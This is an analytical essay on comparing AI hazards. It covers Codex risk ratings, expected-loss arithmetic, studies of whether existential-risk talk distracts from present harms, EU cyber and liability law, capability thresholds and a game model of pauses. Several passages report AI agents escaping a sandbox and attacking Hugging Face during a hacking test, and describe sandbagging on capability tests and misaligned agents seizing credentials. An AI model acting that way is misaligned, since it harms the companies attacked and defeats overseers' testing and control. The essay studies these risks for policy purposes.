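Safety engineers usually compare hazards by likelihood and severity. This works reasonably well for vulnerable code, which causes many limited harms that people can count, but badly for the loss of humanity's future, because nothing like it has happened and experts disagree widely about its probability.

### OpenAI's 2022 ratings of Codex

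Khlaaf and colleagues rated the hazards of Codex with a method that engineers use for safety-critical systems. They based their probability levels on a US military standard and wrote new severity categories to suit language models:

1. Catastrophic: death, permanent total disability, loss of a system, or irreversible and significant environmental damage.
2. Critical: harm that may put several people in hospital, or an error with serious consequences for many people.
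3. Major: injury or a serious error affecting a few people.
4. Minor: injury or error with no long-term harm.

The probability levels are A (frequent), B (probable), C (occasional), D (remote) and E (improbable). Engineers normally multiply probability by severity. Khlaaf and colleagues often lacked the data for that, so they judged the two levels separately and looked up the decision for each combination.

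| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Stop and fix | Stop and fix | Stop and fix | Senior managers decide | Management review |
| 2 Critical | Stop and fix | Stop and fix | Senior managers decide | Senior managers decide | Management review |
| 3 Major | Stop and fix | Senior managers decide | Senior managers decide | Management review | Management review |
| 4 Minor | Management review | Management review | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

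They rated vulnerable code 2B. In their example, a programmer asks Copilot to improve a file that contains a bug, and Copilot adds further flaws that expose the program's users to attack. A 2B hazard is unacceptable until someone reduces it. They expected static analysis, extra training and clear warnings about the model's limits to lower the rating to 2C, a level of risk that senior managers may accept or reject.

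Another hazard was that Codex might help someone build a weapon or an aerospace system. The harm could be deadly, but Codex could handle only narrow, tightly specified tasks, so the rating was 1E. The proposed controls, such as limiting how many requests a user could make, changed the rating to 3E. The lower severity is odd, because a limit on requests might make a weapon harder to build but wouldn't make it less deadly. The change also made no practical difference, since 1E and 3E lead to the same decision.

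Khlaaf and colleagues expected the second hazard to grow as models improved, and wanted regular re-evaluation. As an illustration only, a person applying their method in late 2026 might reason like this:

- Vulnerable code moves from 2B to 2A. Agents often write working programs with security flaws, and they write far more code than Codex did. Controls might bring the rating down to 2B, but probably not to 2C, since GPT-5.6 Sol still failed about a third of the C and C++ tasks when it had a security prompt and insecure surrounding code.
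- Help with dangerous systems moves from 1E to 1D. Agents can now complete whole software projects, so the original reason for an E no longer holds. But a weapon also needs materials, equipment and testing, which code can't supply.

Both new ratings are debatable. The A for vulnerable code is based on how often models write flaws. Someone counting only flaws that attackers had used against many people might choose B or C, because there is much less data on such attacks. For dangerous systems, managers may accept the risk at its current rating, but changing that rating by one letter to 1C would mean stopping operations.

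### One death and eight billion

The top severity category has no upper limit, so it includes both a single death and human extinction. Suppose one hazard would kill one person, another would kill all 8 billion people, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening. The expected number of deaths is 0.00001 for the first and 80,000 for the second. If a rater considers both improbable, both are rated 1E and get a management review.

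A new category for the loss of humanity would separate them, but someone would still have to choose a probability. Khlaaf and colleagues could base their estimates on tests of Codex's abilities. Tests of present-day models are much weaker evidence of whether a future model will seek power and whether people could stop it.

The categories separate lasting harm from temporary harm by ranking permanent disability above an injury with no long-term effects. But a single death and the end of humanity are both permanent, so permanence doesn't distinguish them.

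### A small chance of a large loss

Expected loss gives severity more weight than the rating table does:

expected loss = probability × size of loss

Suppose vulnerable code has a 90% chance of causing a loss of 1 unit, so the expected loss is 0.9 units. If a catastrophe from general AI would cost 10,000 units, its expected loss is larger whenever

p × 10,000 > 0.9

which means that its probability p is above 0.00009, or 0.009%. That is about 1 in 11,000. At Carlsmith's original 5%, the expected loss would be 500 units. At 0.001%, it would be 0.1 units, and vulnerable code would be the larger risk.

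Many published estimates are well above 0.009%. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey of machine-learning researchers whose median estimate was 5% for outcomes such as human extinction. Some writers give much higher estimates. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) criticises two works that, in his reading, treat the destruction or obsolescence of humanity within a decade as almost certain.

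But a person who thinks the danger is remote has no good way to choose between 0.1% and 0.0001%, and here that choice decides which risk is larger. Forecasters have no record of AI catastrophes to check their estimates against, as they do for common events. The size of the loss is also an assumption. If it were a billion units, a chance of about one in a billion would be enough to outweigh vulnerable code. This reasoning would rank almost any sufficiently terrible scenario above harms that are already happening.

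The calculation also compares the total size of each risk, but a government or company needs to know how much of each risk it could remove. Suppose the chance of catastrophe from general AI is 1%, for an expected loss of 100 units. A certain budget could prevent a third of the loss from vulnerable code, which saves 0.3 units. The same budget could instead lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, which saves 0.1 units. Spending it on code would then prevent more loss, even though the risk from general AI is over a hundred times as large. If the budget could lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, it would save 1 unit, and spending it on general AI would be better. Nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research lowers that chance.

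### Recovery, victims and who can act

Mistaken beliefs about vulnerable code are fairly easy to correct, because researchers can attack more programs and publish a new vulnerability rate within months. The argument about risks from general AI is harder to check, because current models provide evidence on only some of its premises, and the most direct evidence for it might come too late to act on.

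The risks also differ in whether people can recover from them. The dentist can't make patient records private again after an agent has exposed them, but she can fix the flaw, and other practices can learn from her mistake. After a permanent loss of human control, nobody would be able to try again. This is a reason to spend more on prevention than on repair, though it doesn't make such a loss more likely.

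Insecure software usually harms the people who depend on it, and small organisations without security staff are badly placed to protect themselves. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that some immediate harms of AI, such as misinformation, would have much greater consequences in the global South. A catastrophe from general AI would affect everyone, including people who have never used a computer.

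Many people can reduce the harm from vulnerable code on their own. For example, a programmer who fixes one vulnerable database query protects the patients whose records it could have exposed, even if other programmers fix nothing. Far fewer people decide how to train the most advanced models, and one developer's caution may achieve little if its competitors don't take similar care.

### Why the risks can't simply be added

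Better coding models could bring general AI closer, so part of the risk from general AI is also an effect of coding models. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they bring it so early that people have too little time to prepare. If the chance of catastrophe is 2% in that case and 1% otherwise, the overall chance is

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 1% = 1.5%

Coding models account for half a percentage point of the 1.5% risk from general AI. Adding that half point to the 1.5% as a separate risk would count it twice and give a total of 2%.

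Khlaaf and colleagues included faster development of neural networks in their 2022 list of hazards because it could make disinformation, deepfakes and surveillance cheaper. They didn't mention general AI there.

Present-day systems can also affect other threats to humanity. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes ways they could do so without human-level AI, and adds that AI could also help people deal with them. Coding models could therefore raise or lower the total risk. For example, a model that helps a hospital repair its software may lower one risk, but its developer also gains money and experience that may raise another.

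### Competition for attention

Some critics think talk of catastrophe distracts from harms AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a *Nature* editorial that made this case and called for serious discussion of actual risks instead. Britain's House of Lords also warned against letting exaggerated fears about humanity's survival draw policymakers' attention away from nearer dangers, including cyberattacks, though it didn't rule out catastrophe.

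In 2024, Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain to test whether this happens to individual people. Some participants read five news headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news stories in one newspaper's style so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

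Headlines about existential risk led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. In the first experiment, these headlines also raised ratings of AI's capacity for immediate harm by 0.18 points. Participants in the third experiment thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they read.

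One result supported the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After adjustment for the large number of tests, the difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The third experiment found a small difference in the opposite direction that could easily have been due to chance. The evidence therefore weighs against a large and consistent distraction effect but doesn't exclude a small one.

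The immediate harms in these experiments were mainly problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses, so the results may not carry over to insecure code. Reading five headlines is also different from following the news for years, and public concern doesn't determine government spending. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes says only that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones.

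*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention are diverted. It also cites researchers who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. This version of the critics' case is more plausible, because a person can worry about two risks at once, but a security specialist who spends a week testing a model for dangerous abilities can't spend that week inspecting clinic software.

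*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for investment in AI than talk of existential risk, which critics say increases hype and investment. The paper accepts that technology executives could distract from present harms by resisting regulation while promoting self-regulation. Talk of catastrophe could also distract if it concerned only imaginary future systems and played down current harms.

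Coding agents make that kind of separation harder because the same incident can matter to both sides. The July attack on Hugging Face was a break-in at a real company and also evidence about whether developers can control more capable systems. Records of how governments and foundations divided their budgets before and after the attack would test displacement better than another survey.

### Security and liability law

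Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. If the booking company learns that criminals are using a flaw in its program, it has to send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These duties also apply to products already on the market, according to Mondaq's *Preparing For The EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

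The main duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess security risks, design their products to be secure, and provide updates throughout a support period. Organisations that support open-source software for commercial use will have lighter duties from the same date.

None of this requires proof that an AI wrote the faulty code, which helps because such proof is often impossible to get. But a warning issued after an attack comes too late to prevent it, and the reporting duty generally doesn't cover flaws that researchers find before criminals do. It is also unclear how the duty would apply to an AI agent that broke in during a test, because the rule concerns exploitation by a "malicious actor" and nobody told the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July to do so.

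The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives companies a different reason to write secure code. A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without showing that anyone was careless. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that software now counts as a product, that courts must consider safety-related cybersecurity when deciding whether it is defective, and that a hacker exploiting the flaw does not reduce the company's liability.

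The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026. Many summaries give the original wording, "after 9 December", which the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected in May. Member states have until 9 December to write the rules into national law. By June only Hungary had done so, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Britain is considering similar rules, with a consultation open until 14 January 2027.

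Only individual people can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of harm. If the booking company's software loses a patient's allergy record and the patient is injured, the patient may have a claim. But if an agent deletes the clinic's diary, the clinic can't use the directive to recover its lost income. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise says that companies selling AI agents under their own brand are liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses.

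The directive would probably not have covered the July attack either, since the main victim was a company and most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI wasn't selling. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a growing debate over who should be responsible for harm during testing. The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament disagreed in October 2026 about whether to bring such rules back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wants new rules to cover development and testing. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, says the EU's AI Act is enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

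Liability for accidents in testing would help with both risks by giving developers a financial reason to isolate dangerous models properly. But it protects only weakly against the worst outcomes. A company that can pay at most 100 units for a loss of 10,000 bears only 1% of the cost, and no court could make it pay after a permanent loss of human control.

### Capability thresholds

A developer can decide in advance that any model reaching a certain ability must have stronger safeguards or stay unreleased. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" cyber levels work roughly like this. This avoids part of the problem with expected loss, because the developer has to find out whether the model can do something dangerous but doesn't need to agree with anyone on the probability of catastrophe.

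*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends setting such limits before deciding whether to continue a project. It quotes advice from the US standards agency NIST that development should safely stop where "catastrophic risks are present" until people can manage them. This advice leaves the developer to decide when a risk is present, so a company that estimates a 0.01% chance of disaster could conclude either that it should stop or that it may continue. Barrett and colleagues also want developers to track important risks they can't yet measure, which a rating table makes easy to neglect.

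Thresholds for hacking ability are relevant to both risks, because a model that can break into well-protected systems is useful to criminals and would be harder to contain if it were misaligned. They do little to prevent vulnerable code, because a model far below any dangerous threshold can still write an insecure appointment search.

They also depend on good tests. One risk Barrett and colleagues list is "sandbagging", in which a model does worse than it could on a test of dangerous abilities. Testing can also be dangerous, as the July attack began during a test of hacking ability.

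### Pauses and the problem of rivals

A pause in training more capable models would give researchers time to study the ones they have. It would do much less to reduce the harms from existing coding models, which programmers and criminals could keep using. Software maintainers would have time to fix known flaws before a better model found more, but they would also wait longer for better repair tools.

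A developer that pauses alone may fall behind. Conitzer analyses this as a game between two parties, each deciding whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting gives a party a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage r to both. If the damage from two such projects adds up, the first party's results are as follows.

| | The other starts | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| It starts | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
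| It holds back | −r | 0 |

Each party gains 1 − r by starting, whatever the other does. When r is below 0.5, both gain if both start. When r is above 1, starting hurts even the party that does it, so both have reason to hold back. When r is between 0.5 and 1, each does better by starting, but if both start, both end up worse off than if neither had. With r at 0.75, for example, each loses 0.5. This middle range is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so an agreement to pause would need a penalty for breaking it.

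The game changes if two projects are no more dangerous than one, for example because such projects either always end in disaster or never do. Suppose r is 1.5. A party would hold back if it expected the other to do the same, since starting would leave it 0.5 worse off. But if the other has already started, holding back leaves it 1.5 worse off, while joining in leaves it only 0.5 worse off. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if the other didn't, but if one does, the other may as well light some too.

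In that case a pause could hold without penalties, provided each party could check that the other was keeping to it. Both versions assume the parties agree on r. If one company thinks the danger is small, it will want to continue even when its rival is willing to stop, so the dispute over probability is also an obstacle to a pause.

### Security work that reduces both risks

Fixing security flaws in widely used software makes it harder for criminals to break in and for a misaligned agent to gain computers or credentials. Strict isolation and narrow permissions also help against both. If OpenAI's sandbox had held in July, the agents' motives would have mattered much less to Hugging Face. These measures are worth having even if the chance of catastrophe is near zero, so people can support them without agreeing on how likely catastrophe is.

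Conitzer joined a group at an October 2026 event that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. One member declined to take part because he couldn't imagine any reasonable list. The others' proposals ranged from fewer cyber vulnerabilities to a deep understanding of how to align advanced AI. Conitzer found the less ambitious conditions, such as better cybersecurity, unsatisfying. Secure computers would help against a stronger version of today's hacking agents, but he thinks people don't yet understand enough about what recursive self-improvement might produce to say what else they would need.
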